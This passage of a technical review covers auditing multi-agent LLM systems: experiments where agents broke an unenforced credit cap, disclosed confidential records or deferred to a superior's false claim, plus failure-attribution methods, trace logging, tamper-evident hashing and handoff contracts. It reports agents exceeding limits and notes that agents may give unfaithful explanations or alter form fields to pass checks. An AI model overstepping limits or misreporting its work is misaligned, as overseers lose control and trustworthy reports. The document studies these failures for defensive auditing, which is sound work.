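The researchers designed the workplaces so that these failures could happen, so the percentages don't estimate how often real companies' agents fail. No software enforced the cap. The payment history listed individual payments without a total, and the software blocked messages in which one agent told another about earlier compensation. Checking the history used up most or all of the time allowed for some tickets, and larger payments raised the customer's satisfaction score. In the confidential-record workplace, the specialist's instructions were to trust its colleague and give a complete answer. Some of these conditions are realistic, since many handbooks contain rules that no software enforces, but few companies would have all of them at once.

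The comparisons between conditions are more useful. The intern and the vice-president made the same false claim to the same ten models, so the difference between 1.7% and 20.0% is good evidence that a superior's position can change what agents check. But all the reviews concerned one incident. The discount and contract experiments also used just one meeting transcript and one contract, so the results cover many models but very few situations.

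The results for individual models are much less certain. Each model had only six runs with the cap, and a score of 2 out of 6 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 70%. Ma and colleagues also report no version in which one agent handled all five tickets, so the experiment can't show how much of the overspending came from dividing the work.

The results depend only partly on an LLM judge. Ordinary code checked whether the agents had broken the cap, blamed the vendor or misrouted the contract, while GPT-5.6 Sol judged the emails and the disclosures. The judge found 70 cases of disclosure. An exact search for the restricted text found only 32 of them, but agents often paraphrased what they revealed. A search for a fixed list of telltale phrases found 64 of the 70 and had no hits in the 20 runs that the judge had cleared, so the true figure is probably much closer to 70 than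 to 32.

### Evidence from other studies

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, found a similar failure with a different kind of limit. A planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 commands for one task. Ordinary teams used between 57 and 72 commands in all five runs. When Heng showed the agents a live count, the median fell from 70 to 29, but four of five teams still exceeded the limit. No team exceeded it when the surrounding software refused the twenty-first command, or when the executor had a fixed quota of 14 commands and the verifier had a quota of 6.

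This agrees with the cap experiment, where most of the agents that broke the cap could already see the total. Information helped in Heng's test, but it wasn't enough. Ma and colleagues' own repair also relies on enforcement. It checks each credit against the customer's running total before anyone pays.

But an enforced limit has to count the right thing. Heng's first safeguard made no difference because it tracked an internal ledger, while the real overspending was in commands. The evidence is also thin, with one author at a company, one model and five runs for each version. A single agent stayed within the budget in all five of its runs, but Heng treats this as a reference point, not as proof that the team structure caused the overspending.

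This does not mean that teams are generally worse. When Heng reanalysed 164 matched sets of published runs, the full team did about as well as a single agent that had all the information. Removing the planner or the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 14 percentage points.

Some failures can survive a check of every link. Heng describes three agents that record the length of a beam in metres, millimetres and inches. If one conversion uses 25 millimetres to the inch instead of 25.4, it may look plausible by itself, but a length of 1 metre comes back as 1.016 metres after passing through all three agents. In a test with 40 tasks, agents that each saw part of the data merged their records, and in nine tasks the merge conflated two different items. Checking the records in pairs caught none of these errors, while checking the whole network removed all nine.

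*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tested six leading models on harmful requests and found that safe behaviour in a single model didn't carry over to hierarchies where one agent delegates to others, even without an attacker. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) define an agent as unsafe if it ever asks a computer to run a program from a dangerous class. They show formally that agents which are provably safe alone can be unsafe as a group. This establishes that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. The idea is older than language models. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites earlier safety research on accidents that arise between controllers when every component works as designed.

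No published study seems to have counted interaction failures in companies' live systems. The nearest substitute is 100 traces from MAST's dataset. These too are benchmark runs, but Ma and colleagues did not design them to produce interaction failures. Their LLM auditor reported such a failure in 29 of the 100. One of these 29 traces closely resembles the supplier report. The orchestrator asked for a count of edits up to June 2023, another agent returned a total that included data from 2025, and the orchestrator gave that total as the final answer without qualification.

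## Which agent caused a failure, and at which step?

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Developers need this to know what to repair, and auditors need it to explain their findings. In the supplier report, the agents that may be responsible include the researcher agent, which returned a figure from the wrong year, and the checker agent, which approved the page. Choosing between them requires evidence from the trace and a rule for assigning blame, and people who study failure attribution don't all use the same rule.

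### The decisive error

Work on this question usually starts from the definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which calls an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest is treated as the cause of the failure.

In symbols, τ is the trace, and Z(τ) is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose that agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, leave the earlier steps as they were, and call the new trace τ′. Then

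Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise.

The blame goes to the pair (i, t) with the smallest t among all the pairs for which Δ(i, t) = 1.

The definition does not fully specify what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later agents also act correctly. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in a run decisive even if it was harmless, because everything after it goes right. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version, in which the system itself continues from the corrected step and may go wrong again.

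Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. Of these failures, 126 come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled for each question, in runs of at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web browsing agent. Those runs have up to 130 steps.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs, or 27 minutes per failure. They often had to visit the same websites as the agents to see whether the information was missing or an agent had overlooked it. They were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion. The labels are therefore expert judgements, not experimental results, about what a correction would have changed.

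The researchers then asked language models to find the same agent and step in three ways. In the first, the model reads the whole log and names both. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. In the third, a binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

The best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for identifying the agent that caused a failure, achieved by reading the whole log at once, and 14.2% for identifying the step, achieved by reading the log step by step. Random guessing would have scored about 21% and 12%, so the models did clearly better than chance on the agent but only slightly better on the step. On the longest runs, all three methods scored close to 0% on the step.

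Even so, weak attribution can be useful across many runs. When Zhang and colleagues added up the verdicts on all the Magentic-One runs, each method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A developer could use such a count to decide which agent to improve first, but an auditor could not rely on it to explain one particular report.

### How later methods work

The most direct way to test a suspected step is to correct it and run the system again from there. Huang and colleagues did this to find out whether local errors mattered. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it to attribute failures in their own benchmark, TraceElephant, which has 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and a coding agent. A model reads the trace and proposes suspect steps, then restarts the run from them to see what a change would do. This raised step accuracy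 from 30.3% to 33.3%, only six more correct answers.

Agents' outputs vary from run to run, so a run replayed with a corrected step may succeed by luck. Replay is therefore good evidence only when compared with replays that leave the step uncorrected, which Huang and colleagues also ran. The correction must not give away the final answer, or the run will succeed whether or not the original step caused the failure. Some steps, such as sending a customer an email, can't be replayed safely outside a test copy of the system.

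Having a model predict the result of a replay takes less compute than running one. In *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model first lists every apparent mistake and then draws a graph of how the steps depend on one another. It links an earlier step to a later one only if it judges the earlier step both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It then uses the graph and the task's correct answer to pick a first candidate for the cause of the failure.

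A second stage looks at the suspect's neighbours in the graph. The model writes a corrected version of the whole trace, joins the first few corrected steps to the original remainder, and predicts the outcome. The stronger suspect is the step whose correction moves the predicted outcome closest to the right answer, compared with correcting only the steps before it. This stage raised average accuracy from 30.1% to 32.7%, but increased the time per trace from about 32 seconds to 300.

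The weakness is that the agents produced the later steps in response to the uncorrected ones. In the supplier report, correcting the researcher's step in the trace would leave the writer's sentence about $48 million unchanged. The model would have to guess what the writer would have written instead, whereas a real replay would show it.

Other methods use a model's internal representations instead of its written answer. As a model processes a trace, it represents each step as long lists of numbers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on these numbers to identify the step that caused the failure. When prompted, Qwen 7B, a small open-weight model, found the step in at most 14.3% of the short Who&When runs, while the classifier found it in 47.6%. The researchers conclude that models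 hold information about the failure that doesn't appear in their answers.

That may be right, but the comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark while the prompted model had none. The classifier may therefore also have learned patterns specific to the dataset, such as where in a run the labelled errors tend to fall. A second experiment provides better evidence. The researchers used parts of the model that attend to the faulty step to influence its written answer, and Qwen 7B's accuracy rose to 30.2% on short runs, but only to 10.7% on long ones.

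Jin and colleagues also use internal states, taken from the larger Qwen3.5-27B. They describe each step partly by how far it differs from the average step in successful runs. A small network then takes the whole trace as input and ranks the steps. Such methods need access to a model's internal states, so they won't work through an ordinary commercial service. However, the model that processes the trace can be different from the one that produced it.

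The communication layout can also help identify the type of failure. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, found that chains of agents tend to lose information, while in systems with a central orchestrator the checks tend to fail. Giving a small model the layout roughly doubled its score for naming the type of failure, from 0.173 to 0.350 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A stronger model improved only from 0.372 to 0.399. The method can suggest where to look, but it doesn't identify the agent or step responsible.

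### How accurate is attribution in 2026?

The table shows how often different methods find the labelled step in Who&When. Each 2026 figure is the best that the researchers report for that column.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Dependency graph and imagined replay (Wang and colleagues) | 53.2% | 24.1% |
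| Internal states of Qwen3.5-27B (Jin and colleagues) | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Prompting recent commercial models (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4% | 39.3% |

The last row is probably the best guide to what an auditor could achieve with current models and no special training. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on the short runs and Claude Opus 4.8 on the long ones. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs. If so, 39.3% means 11 correct answers out of 28, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 58%. The rows also differ in what information the method was given. Wang and colleagues supplied the right answer to the task, which an auditor of a live system may not have.

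The improvement since 2025 is still large, and on long runs it is too large to be chance. But the failed runs are the same ones as before, from 2025 or earlier, and CaptainAgent's teams ran on GPT-4o, so newer agents may fail in ways that are easier or harder to trace.

Jin and colleagues report a much higher figure, 91.4%, on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but they had trained their method on other runs from the same benchmark. Random guessing scores 25.7% there, which means many of its runs must have only a few steps to choose from. When they trained on their own separate dataset and tested on TraceElephant, their method found the step in 35.7% of CaptainAgent runs and 27.0% of Magentic-One runs. A company using such a method on its own workflow should expect accuracy closer to these lower figures unless it has many labelled failures to train on.

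Accuracy is higher for the agent than for the step, and Claude Opus 5 reached 82.1% on the long runs, but agent accuracy may be less useful than it seems. Gemma 4B, a small model, named the right agent in 60.7% of the same runs but found the right step in only 7.1%. It may simply have named an agent that often fails, which would give an auditor little information about that particular run.

Early errors are especially hard to find. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, Chen and colleagues' method found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan may look reasonable until a search based on it fails twenty steps later. For now, an auditor can use automatic attribution to decide which steps to read first, but shouldn't copy its answer into a report.

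### Why two rules can blame different agents

Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the researcher is to blame for the supplier report, because the buyer would have received a correct page if the researcher had returned the 2026 figure. But the planner's earlier decision to send the rule about 2026 filings only to the researcher could also count as an error, since the writer might have rejected the old figure if it had known the rule. Which agent is to blame under the earliest-error rule therefore depends on what counts as an error.

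Chen and colleagues blame the step at which failure becomes inevitable, defined formally as the smallest t for which every feasible continuation of the first t steps ends in failure. The checker is to blame under this definition, because failure became inevitable only when it approved the report. Until then, it could still have asked which year the figure covered or opened the filing.

They add that a later agent takes the blame if it was explicitly responsible for catching the mistake. In their example, one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier assigned to detect such errors lets it through, so the failure is the verifier's. The supplier's checker only had to check the format, so a strict reader could clear it and return the blame to the researcher, because no later agent had the job of catching the researcher's mistake.

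The two rules help with different repairs. The earliest error shows where the wrong information came in, and better instructions for the researcher would make old figures rarer. The last missed chance shows which safeguard was too weak, and a checker that knows the rule and can open the filings might also catch other agents' mistakes. An auditor can report both steps, as long as the report names the rule used to identify each one and the job each agent had at the time.

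Because of this difference, a method that always finds the earliest error would be marked wrong on TraceElephant whenever a later verifier should have caught that error. This may be one reason why Jin and colleagues' method, which looks for the earliest decisive error, scores lower on TraceElephant than on Who&When.

### Does a failure have a single cause?

Both rules attribute a failure to one agent and one step, but some failures can't be attributed that way. In the customer-service case, the billing agent paid $10 and the service recovery agent paid $15 after earlier credits had used up the $40 cap. With everything else unchanged, the total would have been $55 without the billing agent's payment and $50 without the service recovery agent's. Neither correction alone keeps the total within the cap, so neither error is decisive.

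Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the billing agent would be responsible because its payment broke the cap, assuming that nobody could withdraw a credit. When errors jointly cause a failure, Wang and colleagues blame the one whose correction would reduce the failure most, which here would be the service recovery agent's. An auditor who names only one of these agents would be presenting a choice of rule as a finding of fact.

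Wang and colleagues apply their rule to a Magentic-One run about a programming puzzle. A web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on without checking at step 9, and another agent invented a solution from them at step 12. They judge that correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped but not been enough, so they blame step 12. Their judgement is plausible, but it rests on a model's prediction of what the agents would have done.

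Trained people also disagree. When Chen and colleagues' annotators first labelled the runs independently, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They later reached a consensus on the uncertain cases, but that doesn't prove that only one answer was defensible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead allows for several failure-inducing steps and scores a model against the annotators' combined views. This seems fairer where people can reasonably disagree, although the scoring then relies on a model to judge how well the explanations match.

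Sometimes no agent is at fault. A website may be down, a tool may return corrupted data, or the test that marked the run as failed may be wrong. The formula for a decisive error can't identify these causes because it considers only agents' actions. A method that must always name an agent will therefore, in these cases, name one that didn't cause the failure. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, and concludes that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. She recommends that people keep control of the decision about causes. An auditor should at least confirm that the test was sound and the tools worked before looking for an agent at fault.

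Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further and argue that some groups of people and AI agents can't have a single responsible party. They set out four conditions for assigning responsibility fairly:

- A party bears responsibility only if it contributed to the outcome.
- Its share can't exceed what it could foresee.
- At least one party bears a meaningful share.
- The shares add up to full responsibility.

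They prove that no system of single responsibility can meet all four once the agents' autonomy passes a calculable threshold and the group contains a loop in which people and AI agents influence one another. Their example is a hospital system that reallocates ventilators against the doctors' protocol, a decision the doctors didn't make and the developer couldn't foresee.

The proof holds only within its mathematical model. The paper's tests on 3,000 artificial groups can confirm the calculations but can't show how many real workplaces pass the threshold. The proof also requires a loop that includes people, so it wouldn't apply to the supplier report, where four agents work in sequence and the buyer only receives the result. It addresses who should answer for an outcome rather than which step caused it. The company that runs the supplier workflow may have to answer for the report whether the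 researcher or the checker was at fault.

### When "unresolved" is the right verdict

An auditor should leave the cause unresolved if the evidence fits two explanations that would lead to different verdicts. This often happens because the trace is incomplete. For example, if the trace shows a writer agent's output but not its input, the auditor can't tell whether the agent dropped a date or never received it. Chen and colleagues judge that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from its logs, which leave out the agents' inputs.

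The cause is also unresolved if the auditor can't rule out a faulty test or tool, or if corrected replays succeed about as often as uncorrected ones. The same is true if two reviewers apply the same rule to the same evidence and still disagree after discussing it. If they disagree only because they used different rules, the report can give both answers instead of calling the cause unresolved. In the credits case, the record shows who paid what, so the accurate verdict is that two agents broke the cap together.

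An audit can establish that a failure occurred even when it can't determine the cause. If the supplier's trace were lost, the filing would still show that the page broke the buyer's rule. The audit report would then list the missing records and the agents that could have caused the failure, so that the developer could record more next time instead of rewriting the instructions of an agent that may not have caused it.

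## What has to be recorded before a run can be audited?

An auditor can examine only what the software saved during the run. Running the workflow again doesn't bring back a missing record, because the agents may search for different things and write different answers the second time. A usable trace therefore needs these fields for every step:

| Field | What to record | What an auditor can check with it |
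|---|---|---|
| Actor | The agent's name, role and identifier | Which agent took the step |
| Full input | Everything in the agent's context, including its instructions and any text the software added | Whether the agent had the rule or fact it needed |
| Output | The complete, unedited reply | What the agent passed on |
| Tool calls | The tool, its arguments, its result and whether the call succeeded | Whether an error began in a tool |
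| Versions | The model that replied, the instructions, the code and the settings | Whether the finding still applies after an update |
| Permissions | What the agent, and the person it acted for, could read, change or approve | Whether the step was within their authority |
| Order | Start and end times, and the earlier steps that supplied the input | What could have influenced the step |

Chen and colleagues save most of these fields in TraceElephant. Each step has a number, the agent's identity, input and output, and a log of any tool calls. Each run also comes with the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's code. TraceElephant has no separate field for permissions, which an auditor would need in a case like the confidential HR records described earlier.

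For the supplier report, the record of the writer's step could look like this:

```json
{
  "run_id": "supplier-0417",
  "step_id": 3,
  "start": "2026-09-14T10:02:31Z",
  "end": "2026-09-14T10:02:38Z",
  "agent": "writer",
  "model": "example-model-2026-08-01",
  "instructions": "writer-v7",
  "permissions": ["read messages", "edit draft"],
  "input": [
    {"from_step": 1, "text": "Write one page on the supplier's finances."},
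    {"from_step": 2, "text": "Annual revenue: $48 million (2024 filing)."}
  ],
  "tool_calls": [],
  "output": "The supplier has annual revenue of $48 million."
}
```

The writer received the date and dropped it. It had no permission to open the filing, so it couldn't have checked the figure. Neither message contains the rule about 2026 filings, but the auditor still has to read version 7 of the writer's instructions to confirm that the rule wasn't there either. The company must therefore keep the old instructions as well as their version numbers.

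The "from_step" entries matter most when agents work at the same time. TraceElephant numbers the steps in a single sequence, which suits systems where one agent acts at a time. In Anthropic's Research feature, several subagents search in parallel, so step 7 may have started before step 6 finished and without its results. An auditor who had only the step numbers would likely think that step 6 finished first and that step 7 could use its results.

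A company doesn't have to rewrite its agents to collect these records. Chen and colleagues put a small program between the agents and the model provider. The program saved every request and reply and passed them on unchanged. This method can miss events that don't involve a model. For example, when an ordinary program edits a shared file, the change will appear in the trace only if an agent later reads the file.

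### How much do missing inputs matter?

To measure this, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name the responsible agent and the decisive step in each of TraceElephant's 220 failed runs, then removed some fields and asked again. The coding agent works alone, so they treated its planning and tool modules as separate components. The metadata in the table describe the task, prompts, tools and system design.

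| What GPT-4o could read | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Chen and colleagues describe the difference in step accuracy as a 76% improvement over the lower figure, which is equivalent to a fall of about 43% from the higher one. The comparison is somewhat biased towards full traces, because the annotators who decided the correct answers had read the full traces. It also tested an older model rather than human auditors. But the result is plausible, since an output often makes sense only when the reader knows what the agent was responding to.

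In a made-up trace that Chen and colleagues use to illustrate their format, a user asks how a first-time visitor should plan three days at Walt Disney World, and a verifier agent approves the resulting plan as feasible. However, the verifier was asked whether the plan is feasible for a family, which the user never mentioned, and its output doesn't show this discrepancy.

Missing inputs also explain why at least 21% of the failures in Who&When are impossible to attribute reliably. Its logs include the agents' outputs and some of their reasoning, but not their prompts or the exact history each agent could see. For one such failure, Chen and colleagues reran the original system to restore the missing inputs. This resolved most of the ambiguity, although a rerun can only approximate what the agents saw the first time.

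Replaying runs in a working copy of the system helped GPT-4o much less than having complete inputs did. Replay added the three percentage points mentioned earlier, but when GPT-4o didn't have the correct answer to the task, as is usual in a live system, step accuracy rose only from 26.1% to 27.6%. Each replay covered three steps after the change, because chance differences between runs build up over longer stretches. A company that can't afford both should probably save complete inputs before it builds a replayable environment.

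### Why isn't a message log enough?

A complete log of messages can still leave open whether the agents did the required work. The supplier log contains the checker's approval, but it has no entry for the requirement that the revenue figure come from a 2026 filing, so nothing in it marks that requirement as unmet. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, propose a record called iCORE that includes such requirements. They are a different team from the one behind Who&When. The record has three parts:

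- **The cooperation graph** contains the agents' actions, the messages and files they produced, and the connections between them.
- **The obligation graph** contains the pieces of work that the task requires, how they depend on one another, who is responsible for each, and its status.
- **The audit map** connects the two graphs and holds the evidence for every change in the state of the work.

Work is marked "closed" when an agent has carried it out, but "accepted" only after validation. Each piece of evidence includes a claim, the basis for that claim and its issuer. The evidence counts only if it is still current, its issuer has the authority to make the claim, and it passes a validation rule that the developer set before the run. If somebody withdraws the evidence, the work that relied on it needs new evidence.

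In the supplier workflow, "find the revenue in a 2026 filing" would be one obligation. The researcher's reply would appear in the cooperation graph, but the obligation would stay unresolved because the evidence cites a 2024 filing. But if the developer hadn't written the year into the validation rule, iCORE would accept the old figure.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that a monitor that has access only to the pattern of contacts between agents can't always distinguish justified from unjustified work, because two runs may have the same pattern but different evidence. The proof doesn't show that ordinary logs have the same limit, since they also contain the text of the messages.

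Their experiments used small artificial tasks with three agents and deliberate faults, such as missing evidence or work assigned to an unsuitable agent. A monitor with only the cooperation graph scored between 0.81 and 0.95 at detecting unsupported work, where 1 is perfect, but detected no bad assignments. A monitor with only the obligation graph detected every bad assignment but no unsupported work. A monitor with the complete record scored 1 on both, which was almost guaranteed because the researchers define both faults in terms of that record.

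When the iCORE monitor only recorded the work, teams completed as much of the required work correctly as teams with no monitor. When iCORE also rejected unsupported updates and sent the agents feedback, the share of work completed correctly rose from 64% to 79% in 540 controlled runs across all the versions compared. In 108 runs with a language model, it rose from 36% to 67%, and each run took about 17% longer.

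These results are weak evidence about real workflows. In the controlled runs, a small neural network, not a language model, chose the agents' actions. The other runs used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, which only picked actions from a list that already contained the task's values and templates for the evidence.

iCORE also assumes that the agents cooperate and don't act strategically. In one test, the researchers weakened the validator so that it often accepted wrong results. The share of correct work fell from 100% to 70%, while iCORE's own quality score barely changed, from 0.818 to 0.812. An agent that deliberately submitted false evidence could have the same effect if the validator accepted it.

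### From a claim back to its evidence

iCORE requires a developer to define the permitted operations and the rules for evidence in advance, although new obligations can emerge as the agents organise the work. LEDGER, which Kim and colleagues built and tested on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, instead starts from the records of an ordinary session. Its lowest layer contains the messages, tool calls and results, which ordinary code extracts from the session transcript.

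A language model then adds two more layers by grouping the records into evidence, such as a file or a command with its output, and the evidence into phases, such as inspecting the data or validating a result. It also labels the connections between them, for instance "produces", "checked_by" or "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim in the final answer, follow a "supports" link to a table, and continue to the command that produced the table and the original record of that command. In the supplier report, the $48 million would lead back to the 2024 filing, and there would be no "checked_by" link to a check of the year.

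Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions with GPT-5.5. In the first, Codex analysed air-quality data, and the graph linked its report to the tables and plot behind it. The graph also showed that the first script had failed because a software package was missing, and how Codex fixed it. In the second, Codex added a function to a software library. After the first version passed its tests, Codex checked what should happen if a point on the requested route didn't exist, then added a safeguard and another test. Codex mentioned one passing test run in its final message, whereas the graph showed which test covered which behaviour.

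The examples show how a reviewer could use the graph, but Kim and colleagues did not measure its accuracy or test whether reviewers found more errors with it. Each session had only one agent, so it is unknown how LEDGER handles handoffs. Because the model may group or link the records wrongly, Kim and colleagues keep the original records visible and log the model's own work on the graph. An auditor can use the upper layers to find evidence but should cite the lowest layer in a finding.

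### Shared trace formats

A workflow may include agents from several suppliers, and an auditor can compare their traces more easily if the traces use the same fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, publishes conventions for these fields. The basic unit of a trace is the span, a record of one operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the creation and use of agents. The fields include the agent's identifier and version, the model requested and the model that replied. The last two can differ because a provider may answer a request for "gpt-4" with a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613".

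As of April 2026, however, the conventions make input messages, output messages and agent instructions optional, and a developer has to switch them on. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. A company can therefore follow the conventions and still have traces with model names and token counts but none of the text, which is less than Who&When provides. The fields for creating an agent don't include its permissions, so a company has to add those itself.

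The conventions also keep changing. According to the software company Greptime (2026), the part on generative AI changed in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. For example, 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and 1.41 added an operation for starting a whole workflow. Existing tools should keep producing the older format by default, so two tools that both follow OpenTelemetry may use different names for the same thing.

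The old page now contains only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, that the conventions have their own repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026, and the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Until a stable version exists, an auditor should note which version each trace follows.

### Tamper-evident logs

A trace is weak evidence if the audited company can edit it without anybody noticing. The usual protection is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Even a small change to the text produces a completely different fingerprint. The logging software calculates a fingerprint hᵢ for each record rᵢ from the record itself and the previous fingerprint:

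hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

If somebody changes "2024 filing" to "2026 filing" in the researcher's message at step 2, the stored h₂ no longer matches the record. If they also replace h₂, h₃ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

The company could still recalculate the whole chain after an edit, so it has to send the latest fingerprint to an outside party at regular intervals. Anyone can then detect later changes to the records that the fingerprint covers, but not changes made before it was sent, so shorter intervals give better protection.

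A chain of fingerprints can't show that the software recorded everything or that the records were true when they were made. The software adds an agent's false statements to the chain in the same way as true ones.

### Storage and personal data

Full inputs take up far more space than outputs because many systems resend the earlier conversation with every model call. Magentic-One averages about 30 calls per run in TraceElephant. If each call adds 1,000 tokens (word fragments of roughly four characters) and repeats everything before it, the inputs to a 30-call run total 435,000 tokens, or about 1.7 megabytes, although the run produces only 30,000 tokens of new text.

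The software can avoid most of this duplication by saving each message once and listing its identifier in every step that received it. If a message is shortened before it enters an agent's context, the software must record that too, or the record will include text that the agent never received.

Some companies keep only a sample of their traces. If the software chooses the sample when a run starts, the choice can't depend on whether the run fails. A company that keeps 1% of its traces, chosen at the start, probably won't have the trace of a run that a customer complains about. Keeping the trace of every failed run solves part of the problem, but Huang and colleagues found errors in more than half of the successful runs they examined.

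Personal data can limit what a company keeps and for how long. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, bars companies from keeping it longer than they need it. Chen and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using public test tasks and a browser without personal profiles. They also filtered out identifiers automatically and inspected every released trace by hand. A customer-service system can't avoid personal data this way, because its traces contain customers' names and complaints.

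Removing names from the records can destroy evidence. In the case of the $40 cap, an auditor must be able to see that several credits went to the same customer. If the software blanks out the customer's name, the credits look unrelated, but if it replaces the name with the same code throughout, the auditor can still add them up.

Deleting a record also breaks a chain of fingerprints. A company can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its fingerprint in the chain. Deleting the text then leaves the chain intact, although the auditor can no longer read the evidence. Somebody could still recover a short text, such as a phone number, by trying every possible number until the fingerprint matches. To prevent this, the software should add a random value to the text before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that value along with the text.

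### What a log can't show

An agent may have acted even where the trace shows nothing. Kim and colleagues had to copy the whole Codex transcript because the signals Codex sends during a session may not cover every tool. LEDGER also marks missing or unfamiliar entries, so that a reviewer can tell a gap in the recording from an agent's failure to act.

A log also can't show how an agent used its input. The supplier trace proves that the date was in the writer's context when it wrote the sentence about revenue. The record would be the same whether the writer judged the date unimportant or the date had no influence on the sentence.

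An agent's own explanation doesn't prove why it acted. If the writer agent states that it left out the date to save space, the log is evidence only that it made this statement. Kim and colleagues rely on actions, files and checks instead, citing research from 2023 and 2025 on models whose explanations don't match how they reached their answers. Under a similar rule in iCORE, hidden reasoning counts as evidence of completed work only if it leads to something observable.

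An auditor can partly test a stated reason by replaying the step. If the writer says it left out the date for lack of space, the auditor can replay the step with no space limit. The explanation becomes more credible if the writer now includes the date much more often, but lack of space was probably not the reason if it omits the date just as often. Without such a test, the audit report can quote the explanation but shouldn't give it as the cause.

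## How do contracts on the links between agents work, and what do they miss?

A contract on a link sets out what each handoff must satisfy and what happens if it doesn't. The idea comes from design by contract, a method that the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer developed for ordinary software. One example is a routine that withdraws money from an account. Its precondition, which must hold before it starts, is that the amount is no larger than the balance. Its postcondition, which must hold when it finishes, is that the balance has fallen by exactly that amount. An invariant, which must hold throughout, could be that the balance is never negative.

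These conditions also show where to look for a fault. If a withdrawal starts with too large an amount, the calling code is wrong, whereas if the balance is wrong by a cent afterwards, the fault is in the routine itself.

Handoffs between agents can have the same kinds of condition. What the researcher agent sends must meet the researcher's postcondition and the writer agent's precondition. A developer can often test an ordinary routine once and then rely on it, because the same input gives the same result. But an agent given the same input may include the date in one run and leave it out in the next, so software has to check every handoff.

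### A contract for the supplier report

In the supplier example, the researcher sent the writer a sentence: "Annual revenue: $48 million (2024 filing)." Ordinary code can't check free text reliably, so the contract would first make the researcher fill in a form:

```json
{
  "claim": "annual revenue",
  "amount": 48000000,
  "currency": "USD",
  "filing_year": 2024,
  "document": "supplier-annual-2024",
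  "exception_approved_by": null
}
```

The contract could then check this message in four layers.

| Layer | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Every field is present and has the right type | Pass |
| Content | The filing year is 2026, unless there is an approved exception | Fail |
| Evidence | The document is a filing by this supplier and contains the stated amount and year | Pass |
| Authority | The researcher may submit figures, and only the buyer may approve an exception | Pass |

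Only the content layer catches the 2024 figure, but the other layers would catch slightly different mistakes. If the researcher left out the year, the message would fail the format check. If the researcher labelled the 2024 filing as a 2026 one, the message would pass the content check but fail the evidence check. If the researcher entered the planner as the person who approved an exception, the authority check would stop the message.

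The contract also needs a rule for messages that fail. The software could return the message to the researcher with the reason, allow two more attempts, and then ask a person. Returning the reason makes the evidence layer more important, because an agent that learns the year must be 2026 may simply change the number in the field.

The link from the writer to the checker needs its own contract, because the writer could still drop the year from the draft. Whoever writes these contracts should take the rule from the buyer's request. The planner gave the rule only to the researcher, so a contract based on the planner's message to the writer would have no condition about dates.

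### Compliance as a probability

Few language models would keep every rule at every step of a long session, so *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) separates hard rules from soft rules. A single violation of a hard rule breaks the contract, but an agent may briefly break a soft rule if it recovers.

A contract in this framework has four parts. Preconditions must hold before the agent starts. Invariants apply to its state at every step, and can be hard, such as never disclosing personal data, or soft, such as keeping a professional tone. Governance rules, such as a spending limit, apply to its actions. The recovery part lists steps to take when the agent breaks a soft rule, such as asking the model to rewrite its answer.

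Three numbers define compliance: a probability p, a tolerated deviation δ and a recovery time of k steps. If the preconditions hold, the agent must meet two guarantees:

P(all hard rules hold at every step) ≥ p

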